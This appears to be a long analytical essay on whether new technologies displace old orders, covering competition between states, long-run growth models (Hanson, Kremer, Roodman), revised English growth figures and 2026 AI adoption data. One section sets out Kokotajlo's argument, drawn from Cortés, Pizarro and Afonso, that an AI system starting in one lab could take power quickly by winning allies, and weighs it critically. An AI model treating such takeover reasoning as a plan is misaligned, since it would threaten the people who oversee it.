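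Russia is a difficult case for this theory. It was even larger than China, yet it abolished serfdom in 1861, five years after losing the Crimean War, and did not break up. Haym and Motin instead argue that China's long dominance made its elite slow to doubt methods that had always worked, whereas Japan's leaders were used to being weak. That fits the conservative belief of the 1860s that China could beat the Europeans if it really tried. But China was both larger than Japan and long dominant, so comparing the two countries cannot show whether size or dominance mattered more. China was also fighting the Taiping war, which killed perhaps 20 million people, just when Japan was starting to reform, and Japan's leaders had the benefit of watching China lose first.

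### Competition between states

A foreign threat can lead a ruler to permit a technology he would otherwise block. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the vulnerable ruler blocked the technology because blocking was worth 90 to him and permitting it was worth 72. Suppose a stronger neighbour may now conquer him if his country falls behind, which cuts his chance of surviving without the technology from 0.90 to 0.70. Blocking is then worth only 70, so he permits the technology.

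Milner and Solstad (2021), in *Technological Change and the International System*, tested whether governments behave this way in general. They followed 20 technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. To measure competition they used the concentration of power among states:

C = √[(Σ sᵢ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

Here n is the number of states and sᵢ is each state's share of the world's resources, averaged over total and urban population, military spending and personnel, iron and steel production, and energy use. C is 0 if all states are equal and 1 if one state has everything. With four states, one holding 70 per cent and the others 10 per cent each, C is 0.6. Its actual value has stayed between 0.22 and 0.42. Milner and Solstad treat a low value as a sign of strong competition, and found that disputes and wars were more common when power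 was more evenly spread.

When C fell by one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, the use of new technologies per person grew by 5.6 per cent a year instead of 4.26 per cent, or about 31 per cent faster. At that rate, use would double in about 12 years instead of 16. The effect was larger than that of civil war, interstate war or a more democratic government. Excluding televisions and cash machines, which are of little help against an enemy, made the effect about a fifth larger.

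The result could be circular, because the measure of concentration includes steel output and energy use, which depend on a country's technology. Milner and Solstad repeated the analysis without those two components and got a slightly larger effect. They also found that changes in concentration helped to predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. The harder problem is that the data come from a single history of great-power politics. They contain tens of thousands of observations of technology but only a few large swings in concentration, some of which coincided with world wars that changed much else.

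The paper's historical example is Sweden, where parliament had refused to fund railways for more than 25 years. It agreed to large public investment soon after the Crimean War broke out in October 1853. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later arranged the finance as minister, compared railways to fortifications. By the early 1870s the government was spending almost 15 per cent of its revenue on them. The timing is persuasive, but the concentration of power had fallen by only a third of a standard deviation since 1845. By the estimate above, that would add less than half a percentage point to the yearly growth of technology use. A war nearby probably frightened Swedish politicians far more than a gradual change in the world's balance of power did, and Perry's ships surely had the same effect in Japan.

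### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) compares three commanders from much earlier periods. From these cases, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that a small force doesn't need an overwhelming advantage to take power quickly.

| Commander | Years | European troops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | 1519–21 | About 500 at first, 1,000 at the end | Took Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital |
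| Francisco Pizarro | 1532–33 | 168 at first | Captured the Inca emperor, then the capital |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | 1506–13 | Usually about 1,000 | Seized ports around the Indian Ocean |

Kokotajlo was answering a view he had met in discussions of AI, that a system starting in one laboratory would need almost godlike powers to take over because it would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined. The conquistadors had steel, horses and guns, but the guns were slow to reload, and many of the men swapped their metal armour for Aztec quilted cotton. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training could have conquered Mexico, so he adds experience as a second advantage. The Portuguese had spent decades seizing ports and building forts along the African coast, and Pizarro could copy Cortés's trick of taking an emperor hostage, while the emperors had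 never dealt with such people.

A small advantage could then grow. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as persuading people to obey, with each victory bringing allies for the next battle. Cortés began the final siege in May 1521 with between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, who made up at least 98 per cent of his army.

Historians put more weight on those allies. The archaeologist David Carballo, writing for Oxford University Press (2021), calls the story of 500 Spaniards toppling an empire a falsehood, because it leaves out tens of thousands of Mesoamerican fighters, guides and translators. Publishers Weekly's review of *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, by the historian Matthew Restall, describes the conquest as in many respects a civil war between native peoples. This fits Kokotajlo's account of how Cortés won, but it makes it less remarkable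 that he started with so few men. His main allies, the Tlaxcalans, were already at war with the Aztecs, and the 500 Spaniards tipped the balance in that existing conflict.

The other main reply is about disease, which Restall puts first among five factors he thinks together explain the outcome. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed the emperor who had driven the Spanish out of Tenochtitlan. An epidemic and a civil war had weakened the Incas before Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo answers that Cortés had held one emperor hostage before smallpox appeared, that the disease also killed Cortés's allies, and that a huge army still defended Tenochtitlan. He also points out that disease did not help Afonso.

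Those answers explain the capture of Tenochtitlan better than what followed. The Spanish later broke their treaties and ruled their former allies, which would have been much harder if epidemics had not killed most of the population over the next century. Afonso's success was also more limited than Kokotajlo suggests. He failed to take Aden in 1513, so Portugal never closed the Red Sea route to its rivals. *Myths of military revolution*, an article by the political scientist Jason Sharman, attributes European expansion before the industrial revolution to local allies and to deference towards strong states in Asia and Africa, not to new weapons or tactics. StrategyPage's *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion*, a review of Sharman's later book, notes that Europeans won large land empires in the Americas, where disease helped them, but mostly small coastal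 footholds in Africa and Asia. Steel and horses were also new to the Americas, so this contrast does not isolate the effect of disease, but it is good evidence that European weapons were not enough.

The conquests also replaced rulers faster than they replaced the social order. For years the Spanish worked through local nobles and demanded tribute and forced labour much as the Aztecs had. A farmer outside the capital might have noticed the epidemic long before any change in who owned the land.

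### Power and growth statistics

Kokotajlo has since argued that power can change hands before economic growth becomes unusual, so output would give little warning of what AI is about to do. AI might become skilled at politics or war before it has the skills needed to speed up a whole economy. A system that cost a million dollars a day to run could advise a political faction but would be far too expensive to replace ordinary workers. Companies would also need years to build new factories, while Cortés took Mexico in two years.

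His historical evidence is that world output in 1700 still seemed to be on its ancient trend, but Europeans already ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans. He thought it was clear by 1700 which part of the world would dominate the rest.

One reader replied that European growth was already extraordinary by 1700, and used population as a rough guide to output.

| Yearly population growth | 1000–1500 | 1500–1700 | 1700–1820 |
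|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.14% | 0.39% | 0.76% |
| Spain | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.28% |
| World | 0.09% | 0.18% | 0.41% |

Kokotajlo objected that world output had grown faster than 0.14 per cent a year in several earlier centuries. The reader replied that one fast century proves little, since populations recover quickly after disasters, but that averaging 0.14 per cent over five hundred years was remarkable. At that rate the world's population would have grown more than 4,000-fold between 5000 BC and AD 1000, but the usual estimates are closer to 50-fold. Kokotajlo accepted that the industrial revolution supported his claim less than he had thought, though he still considered it plausible that power could shift first.

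The reader's case is strong for Britain but much weaker for Spain, which made the conquests. Spain's population grew hardly any faster in the two centuries after 1500 than in the five before, so nobody could have used Spain's growth to predict the fall of Mexico. Kokotajlo dates the shift in power in Asia too early. In 1690 the English East India Company had to beg the Mughal emperor's pardon and pay a fine after losing a war against him. It won control of Bengal only after the battle of Plassey in 1757, when the commander of the opposing army changed sides, and Britain did not defeat China until 1842. British growth had risen well before either victory.

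Economic historians usually date Japan's sustained modern growth from the 1880s. The samurai had already lost their stipends by then, so they could not have foreseen the loss from Japan's growth figures. British landowners, by contrast, kept much of their power for decades after growth sped up.

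## Whether the industrial revolution broke the trend of economic growth

British growth rose during the industrial revolution and world growth followed, but economists disagree about whether this broke the earlier trend. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, treats as undisputed that growth over the last two hundred years has been far faster than under foraging or farming. The industrial revolution may have started a new kind of growth, or growth may have been accelerating for thousands of years and only then become fast enough to notice. The preemption hypothesis includes a claim of discontinuity, which is much weaker if the earlier trend already predicted the rise.

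Both readings rely on nearly the same data. DeLong (1998) estimated world output over a million years, starting from population figures of about 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1, 425 million in 1500 and 6 billion when he wrote. For early periods, he inferred income per person from the rate of population growth, using a relationship observed between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War. The oldest output figures therefore depend on guesses about population and on the assumption that this relationship also held in early periods.

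### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson's forecast of a world economy that doubles every few weeks comes from an attempt to describe two million years with a handful of steady growth rates. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, began by adding several exponential curves together:

Y(t) = c₁·2^(t/D₁) + c₂·2^(t/D₂) + …

Y is world output in year t, each D is the doubling time of one growth mode, and each c sets that mode's initial size. A fast mode can exist for a long time without affecting the total. For example, farming populations grew for several thousand years before farming became the larger part of the economy, and overall growth rose to the farmers' rate only then.

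In the version he prefers, Hanson combined the old and new modes as

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

where x and y are their outputs. With a = 1 this is simple addition, and a larger a makes the switch more sudden. He estimated a at 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour. For industry he estimated 0.094, a very gradual switch, perhaps because industry and farming made each other more productive.

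| Mode | Doubling time | Date it began to dominate | Speed relative to the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 times |

On Overcoming Bias Hanson described the past switches as cutting the doubling time by a factor of more than 150, and assumed that the next would be similar. He put the current doubling time at about 15 years, so the new one would be

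15 years / 150 = 0.1 years, or about five weeks

He also wrote that each earlier switch took no more than a quarter of the old doubling time. A quarter of 15 years is three years and nine months, shorter than the maximum term of a British Parliament.

The factor of 150 is inconsistent with a doubling time of 15 years. Industry is 144 times as fast as farming only if its doubling time is 6.3 years. With a doubling time of 15 years, it is about 60 times as fast, and another speed-up of that size would bring the doubling time down to three months. That would still be extremely short, but it is more than twice as long as five weeks.

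There is also little sign of the economy doubling every 6.3 years. Hanson's preferred model predicted that growth would reach this rate, the full speed of the industrial era, in about 2020, but the world economy took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. His simpler model, a sum of exponentials, has done better. When fitted only to data up to 1900, it predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, while the preferred model predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold.

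The forecast's main weakness is that it is based on only two switches in human history, to farming and to industry. Hanson gets a third from the growth of animal brains, which he concedes is not directly comparable to economic output. Two or three cases can establish little, and his estimates of when the next switch will come vary widely. If industry lasts for as many doublings of world output as farming or hunting did, the next switch should have come in 1976 or 1996. If it lasts for as many doublings as brain growth did, the switch will come in 2072. A different way of counting the doublings gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

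### Kremer's model of population and invention

Other economists think a single equation can describe the whole period. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, started from the fact that an invention costs the same however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large improves its technology twice as fast. He combined this with Thomas Malthus's assumption that the population grows until income falls back to a fixed level.

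With the amount of land fixed, output is A·p^α, where A is the level of technology, p is population and α is labour's share of output. Income per person is then A·p^(α−1). For this to stay at the Malthusian level, population has to grow 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. If technology grows at the rate g·p, where g is inventiveness per person, then

growth rate of p = g·p / (1 − α)

The growth rate of population is therefore proportional to population. We can check this against Kremer's own estimates by dividing the growth rate by population. If the rule held exactly, this ratio, shown in the last column, would be constant.

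| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year over the following period | Growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.034% | 6.7% |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14% | 2.8% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.33% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.59% |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33% | 0.54% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.64% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.51% |
| 1950 | 2,516 | 1.82% | 0.72% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.81% | 0.41% |

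Between 1500 and 1950, the ratio mostly stays between 0.5 and 0.7 per cent while population grows sixfold, which is a close fit for such a simple model. Before 1500, the ratio varies twentyfold.

Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from each other at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 the largest, Eurasia and Africa together, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. This supports his mechanism without relying on guesses about the growth of ancient populations. But a larger region also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, and there are too few regions to separate the effect of that advantage from the effect of having more inventors.

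### Why hyperbolic growth reaches infinity

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied a more flexible equation to world output since 10,000 BC. Without the random shocks and depreciation that he added, it is

growth rate of y = s·y^B

where y is output and s is a constant. If B is 0 the growth rate never changes and growth is exponential. If B is 1 the growth rate is proportional to size, as in Kremer's model. For any B above 0, growth is hyperbolic, and the solution is

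y(t) = (y₀^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

where y₀ is output at the start. The expression in brackets shrinks by the same amount every year until it reaches zero. Because its exponent is negative, output becomes infinite at that moment. The number of years until then is 1/(B·r), where r is the growth rate at the start. With B = 0.55, which is Roodman's preferred estimate, an economy growing at 1 per cent a year has about 180 years left and one growing at 3 per cent has about 60.

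The doubling times show why the date is finite. With B = 0.55, each doubling takes 68 per cent as long as the one before. The doubling from 2000 to 2019 took 19 years, so the next would take 13, the one after that 9, then 6. Infinitely many doublings would follow 2019, but they shorten so quickly that together they would take only 41 years, ending in 2060. Roodman's full model gives a median date of 2047, with a margin of 16 years either way. His date is earlier because the economy has recently grown more slowly than his equation predicts for its size.

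Roodman takes the infinite output his equation predicts as a sign that the equation stops applying at some point, and that the economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, his simulated economy took off and then collapsed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to population and projected that it would become infinite in November 2026. The population growth rate instead peaked in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

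The equation fits the data well, and it also has a basis in economic theory. A simple example on the website of Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Roodman worked, begins with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which produce one unit of output. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology as well makes it four. If people then invest in the same proportions as before, each input grows from two units to six and output rises to 36. Growth speeds up because everyone can use the same idea at once. Robert Solow assumed in his standard growth model that technology improves at a fixed rate, however much a society invests in it, so growth in his model does not speed up in this way.

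### How unusual nineteenth-century growth was

The industrial revolution seems to lie close to the trend when the curve is fitted to the whole period, which is not surprising because the fit already includes data from the industrial revolution. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) runs a fairer test. It fits the model only to data up to 1700, simulates many possible histories from 1700 to 1820, and checks where actual output fell among them. It then repeats this for later dates, each time using only the earlier data.

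World output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. A result that high should occur about one time in twenty, which is only mildly surprising on its own. But output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the model by then took the earlier fast growth into account. If the results were independent, three in a row above the 90th percentile would occur about once in a thousand tries. The four figures since 1990 were all unusually low.

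Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and the later figures support this more than he suggests. Growth was above the accelerating trend for a century and then below it, as we would expect if the economy had moved once from a low growth rate to a high one and stayed there. A steadily accelerating economy should have kept accelerating after 1960.

His simulations also show how much the date of the take-off could depend on luck. All began in 10,000 BC, but growth exploded by 3000 BC in one simulated economy and had still not exploded by AD 5000 in others. If the model is roughly right, an industrial revolution a thousand years earlier or later would not have been surprising, and we cannot infer much about the importance of any one British invention from when growth took off.

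AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020), the best-known version of the opposite result, reports that the revolution is almost perfectly on trend on a graph of the economy's size against its doubling time. The group calls this analysis "very crude" and says it has no considered view. Both axes of the graph are logarithmic, and growth rates in this data span about five orders of magnitude, so a doubling of the growth rate moves a point by only 6 per cent of that range. A change in growth large enough to transform a country could therefore look like a small deviation from the trend.

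AI Impacts' older page, *Historical economic growth trends*, estimates that each doubling of the economy has multiplied its percentage growth rate by between 2^0.5 and 2^0.75 (about 1.4 to 1.7), close to Roodman's result. It also finds that growth fell far behind this trend during the twentieth century. One possible reason is that richer people have fewer children, so more output no longer leads to more inventors. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* argues that AI able to replace workers could restart the acceleration.

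### Garfinkel and Christiano on the early data

All these tests depend on figures for periods in which hardly anyone counted people or goods. Garfinkel (2020) investigated their sources in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*. As far as he could establish, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel concludes that growth certainly increased in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but that there is almost no evidence that this continued an older acceleration. A single transition fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration does.

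The evidence that growth accelerated before the industrial revolution depends heavily on the estimate of world population in AD 1. In Kremer's figures, population grew by 0.037 per cent a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and by 0.061 per cent a year from then to 1500, so growth appears to speed up. But if 255 million people were alive in AD 1, instead of the 170 million he uses, growth slowed from 0.042 per cent a year before that date to 0.034 per cent after it. An error of that size is quite possible, since one widely used database gives a range of 75 per cent either way for that year.

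Roodman tested his result against errors in the data. When he lowered all his output figures, the oldest ones most, B fell to 0.49. When he raised them in the same way, B rose to 0.62. The explosion date moved by only a few years in each case. But this test assumes that all the early estimates are wrong in the same direction, so it doesn't cover the case in which the figure for AD 1 is too low and the figures on either side are right.

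Garfinkel also looked at archaeological estimates, including some based on the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period, a rough guide to population. Several regions had isolated bursts of fast growth before AD 1. He considers the best of this evidence weakly inconsistent with steady acceleration. He also thinks Kremer's model overstates how much invention contributed to pre-industrial growth, since farming societies also grew by clearing land and spreading existing crops.

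In the comments on Garfinkel's essay, Paul Christiano agrees that the data from AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but he thinks this removes only one piece of the evidence for continuous acceleration. Growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better, and three exponential curves fit that period terribly, even though they have more adjustable numbers than Roodman's equation and so ought to fit much better. Christiano suspects that people take separate revolutions seriously mainly because of a traditional story about history, which is no more reliable than the figures Garfinkel rejects. He also distrusts the radiocarbon evidence, because people leave different remains when they change how they live.

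His point about adjustable numbers also applies to Hanson's paper. Hanson reported an average error of 1.8 per cent for four exponential curves and 10 per cent for a hyperbola, but the four curves have eight adjustable numbers and the hyperbola has at most three.

Christiano's argument from the period after 1500 is less persuasive, because growth would also have accelerated in that period if the world had moved from one growth rate to another over several centuries. The two accounts differ mainly about what happened before 1500, and Garfinkel has shown that we know very little about that. Roodman's results for 1820 to 1913 and for the years since 1990 somewhat favour a single transition, though they come from only one model.

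The two men are closer on what could cause a sudden change. Christiano accepts that the move from foraging to farming could have produced one, because farmed food would eventually exceed foraged food. He knows of no equally simple explanation for a sudden change from industry. He suggests instead that world growth can appear to jump when a small group that has long grown faster than everyone else becomes a large part of the total, and England is the obvious candidate for such a group.

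### Revised estimates of English growth

In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published what became the standard figures for British growth, which showed it taking off in the late eighteenth century. In the 1980s the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley argued that these figures were much too high, and their lower estimates became the new standard.

| Growth of British income per head, per year | Deane and Cole | Crafts's revision |
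|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.52% | 0.17% |
| 1800–1830 | 1.61% | 0.52% |

Much of the dispute was about how to average industries that grew at very different speeds. Suppose cotton output grows by 9 per cent a year and all other industrial output by 1 per cent. If cotton is 3 per cent of industry, the total grows by about 1.2 per cent. If a statistician gives cotton a weight of 20 per cent, the total appears to grow by 2.6 per cent. Cotton was about 3 per cent of British industry in 1770 but around a fifth by 1831, so an index that used later weights for the early years overstated industrial growth. Crafts and Harley gave more weight to trades such as building and leather, which had changed little.

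The revised figures still show the acceleration. Growth roughly triples around 1800 in both columns, but in the new one it starts from only 0.17 per cent a year. At that rate, income rises by 11 per cent over sixty years, too little for most people to notice. The figures Crafts later used in his study of steam put the larger change after 1831, and steam had contributed very little by then.

Stephen Broadberry and four co-authors extended the record back to the Middle Ages in *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* (2015). They estimated output from farm accounts, customs records and similar sources instead of inferring it from wages. In 1990 dollars, income per head was about $750 in 1300 and $1,100 in 1400, after the Black Death had left fewer people to share the land. It was still about $1,100 in 1650, then rose to roughly $1,550 by 1700, $2,100 by 1800 and $3,000 by 1850.

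Those figures imply that average income grew by about 0.7 per cent a year between 1650 and 1700, 0.3 per cent in the eighteenth century, and 0.7 per cent again between 1800 and 1850. But population hardly changed in England from 1650 to 1700, while it nearly doubled in Britain from 1800 to 1850. Total output therefore grew about three times as fast in the later period.

### When English productivity began to grow

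Income per head can rise because people have better techniques or because there are fewer of them. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, tried to separate the two causes for England from 1250 to 1870. A simplified form of their method is

ln w = ln A − α·ln L + constant

where w is the real wage, A is productivity, L is the amount of labour, and α is how strongly extra workers on the same land push wages down. If α is 0.5 and a plague kills half the workers, wages rise by 41 per cent with no change in productivity. When the population recovers, wages should fall back to where they were. If they stay higher, productivity must have risen.

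English wages rose after the Black Death and fell again as population recovered, so Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity growth was zero before 1600. After that, wages and population could both rise.

| Period | Productivity growth per decade | Total over the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1250–1600 | 0% | 0% |
| 1600–1800 | 2% | about 49% |
| 1810–1860 | 5% | about 28% |

By these estimates, productivity began to grow more than a century before Thomas Newcomen's engine and about 160 years before the spinning jenny. More of the total gain came before 1800 than in the fifty years after 1810. So the machines cannot have started the growth, though they may have helped to speed it up.

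All three versions of the paper have productivity starting to grow in 1600, but the exact growth rates are less certain. The 2021 draft, whose abstract Marginal Revolution reproduces, put growth at 4 per cent a decade between 1600 and 1810. Bouscasse and colleagues' draft of March 2023 put it at 3 per cent a decade from 1600 to 1760, rising to 6 per cent from 1770. The drafts therefore differ on whether growth picked up around 1770 or around 1810, which matters to anyone trying to connect the increase to particular inventions.

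Bouscasse and colleagues also find that much of the faster growth in output during the industrial revolution came from land becoming less important rather than from faster productivity growth. In the simplified equation, doubling the number of workers raises total output by 41 per cent if α is 0.5. If more of them work in mills and α falls to 0.2, the same doubling raises output by 74 per cent. As land became less important, a growing population could therefore add far more to output without any improvement in technique.

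The estimate of zero productivity growth before 1600 is weak evidence against Kremer's model. World population grew by about 0.1 per cent a year between 1200 and 1600. If land's share of output was a third, as Kremer suggests, his model implies that technology improved by only about 0.35 per cent a decade, which no one could reliably distinguish from zero in medieval wage records. The rise to 2 per cent a decade after 1600 is harder for him to explain, because nothing in his model would make one small country speed up so much sooner than the rest of the world.

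### World, country and industry

The size of the break depends heavily on what we measure.

| Measure | Earlier growth per year | Later growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Output of one spinner | little change before 1760 | about 7%, 1760–1830 |
| English productivity | 0.2%, 1600–1800 | 0.5%, 1810–1860 |
| World output | 0.3%, 1500–1820 | 0.9%, 1820–1870 |

The break is indisputable in spinning, where machines raised a worker's output more than a hundredfold within a long lifetime. English productivity grew two and a half times as fast as it had over the previous two centuries. The economic historian Angus Maddison's figures show world growth tripling, but they can reveal almost nothing about Britain, which produced only about 5 per cent of the world's output in 1820. A rise of two percentage points in Britain's growth rate would have raised the world's by a tenth of a point.

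The answer also depends on whether growth is measured by total output or by income per person. Roodman found that his equation described world output well, but when he fitted it to income per person, the typical simulated history reached infinity by 6600 BC. Income had stayed near subsistence for thousands of years and then risen steeply, which is hard to fit with a smoothly accelerating curve. For most of history, output grew mainly through population growth, so the smooth trend in output is largely a trend in population.

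How sudden the switch to industry looks depends on the time scale. Hanson can call it sudden because he measures it against a farming economy that took 909 years to double. On a graph covering two million years, the change looks like a vertical line. But even a quarter of farming's doubling time is 227 years, almost three times as long as British landowners' whole retreat from government, from 1832 to 1911.

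## How fast AI has spread by late 2026

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made generative AI (programs that produce text, code or images on request) popular. By February 2026 ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, according to company figures that AI Frontier cites. By comparison, James Watt had not yet put his steam engine into commercial use four years after he patented it.

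A count of users doesn't measure how much of the old order a technology has displaced, because someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts the same as a programmer who hands it half a day's work. We have to ask separately whether AI can do a job, whether people have access to it, how much they use it, whether employers have rearranged work around it, and whether the economy produces more as a result.

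### Access without new equipment

In August 2024, 21 months after ChatGPT's release, nearly 40 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI. The figure was 20 per cent for the internet after two years and for the personal computer after three (Harvard Gazette, 2024). Generative AI also spread faster at work, reaching about 44 per cent of workers in a third of the time that personal computers took, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming compile from regular surveys.

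Those comparisons are unfair to the older technologies. IBM's personal computer of 1981 cost more than $1,500, and a household that wanted the internet in 1995 needed a computer, a modem and a subscription. A ChatGPT user needed only a web browser, and the basic service was free. The Decoder attributes AI's faster start largely to existing digital infrastructure. AI companies had to build data centres, but their customers had already paid for the devices and networks. The lags for steam and electricity likewise depended on how much of the system existed when the count began.

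The reason for the speed hardly matters to the preemption hypothesis, though. AI relies on cables laid years ago, but that gives no extra warning to a worker whose employer can start using AI tomorrow.

### Utah's prescriptions and California's freeways

AI needs government permission to prescribe drugs or carry passengers, but not to draft letters. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews them after they are issued until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines.

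The software could presumably handle its thousandth patient as easily as its first, so the law limits how fast its use can grow here. But the stages also test whether the system works, and 500 acne patients is not many. The short list of drugs and the restriction to one state will probably limit the AI for longer than the supervision does.

California's dispute with Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is harder to classify. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that the company gives more than half a million rides a week. In Waymo's analysis of over 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Yet California barred the cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic.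 Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets.

The system works, judged by its average crash rate. But the officials were responding to a particular fault that the average does not show, so the delay is partly legal and partly technical. British rules for road vehicles held back the petrol car because Parliament took years to revise them, whereas California can lift its ban as soon as it is satisfied with a repair. Driverless taxis are a fairer comparison with earlier machines than chatbots are, because somebody has to build and maintain each vehicle.

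Other laws apply to the companies that develop the models. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). These duties leave customers free to use the models. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, August 2026) describes stronger powers in the European Union. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission, like the Ottoman sultans, has authority over a whole market, but if it restricted one company's model, Europeans could still turn to a competitor's.

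### How often people use it at work

Surveys give very different figures for the share of American workers who use AI in their jobs. The Federal Reserve's household survey of October 2025 found that one in four did, according to The Washington Times (2026). A Census Bureau survey found that about 55 per cent did, according to CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* (2026). Much of the difference is probably because the first survey asked about generative AI and the second about AI in general. The share also depends on how often workers must use AI to be counted. In a poll of 23,717 workers, which The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* describes, 50 per cent used AI at least a few times a year, 28 per cent at least a few times a week, and 13 per cent every day.

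Harvard University's tracker has the advantage of using the same questions each time. In August 2026, 60.8 per cent of working-age adults used generative AI for some purpose and 40.5 per cent of workers used it for their jobs, but time spent using it made up only 5.3 per cent of all working hours.

Use at work may have stopped growing during 2026. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Jeffrey Allen, 2026) puts it at about 41 per cent in November 2025. *AI Use in the Real World* (Nielsen) puts it at 43 per cent early in 2026, and gives an average of 32 per cent for six European countries. Each round of the survey covers roughly 3,500 workers, so a figure near 40 per cent could be off by about two points, and neither the rise nor the later fall means much. *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab) notes that one recent series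 shows work use falling while two others show it still rising.

People in the same job also use AI unevenly, which averages do not show. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers which of up to ten important tasks in their occupation they performed, and which of those they used AI for. Adoption exceeded 20 per cent in four out of five occupations, but exceeded 70 per cent in only one in six. Among individual tasks, two in five had adoption above 20 per cent and none had adoption above 70 per cent.

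Clerical workers used AI less than experts' ratings of their tasks would predict. Bick and colleagues suggest that privacy rules, compliance rules and modest technical skills may hold them back. People who already used AI for one task were more likely to use it for others, which suggests that much of the difficulty is in learning how to start. If so, use could deepen for years even if the models don't improve, whereas the Liverpool coaches were replaced suddenly.

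### How many firms use it

Every two weeks, the Census Bureau sends a survey to about 200,000 American businesses and asks whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) reports that the share using it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about use in "any of its business functions", and the share jumped to 17.3 per cent. It had reached 24.6 per cent by 4 October 2026, according to the series reproduced in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

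The Bureau then changed the question again because an executive order had renamed AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, found that it was asking whether firms used "Super Intelligence or SI", with the old name in brackets. In the first two surveys with this wording, 24.2 and 25.0 per cent of firms said yes, so the new name seems to have had little effect. The share of firms answering that they didn't know rose to 13.9 per cent, though IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) stresses that nobody has shown that the new wording was the cause.

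A figure of 25 per cent understates the share of people who work at firms that use AI. Among businesses with at least 250 employees, an average of 40.7 per cent used it in the surveys up to early October. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that these firms employed 32 per cent of workers. An Atlanta Federal Reserve survey from the same months gave 78 per cent. Brown (2026), in *Every AI Adoption Number Is True*, explains that the Atlanta survey also weights firms by headcount, so it counts a company's whole workforce if one executive reports some use of AI.

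FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September 2026. That figure comes from Ramp, a corporate card provider whose customers are probably quicker than most to buy software.

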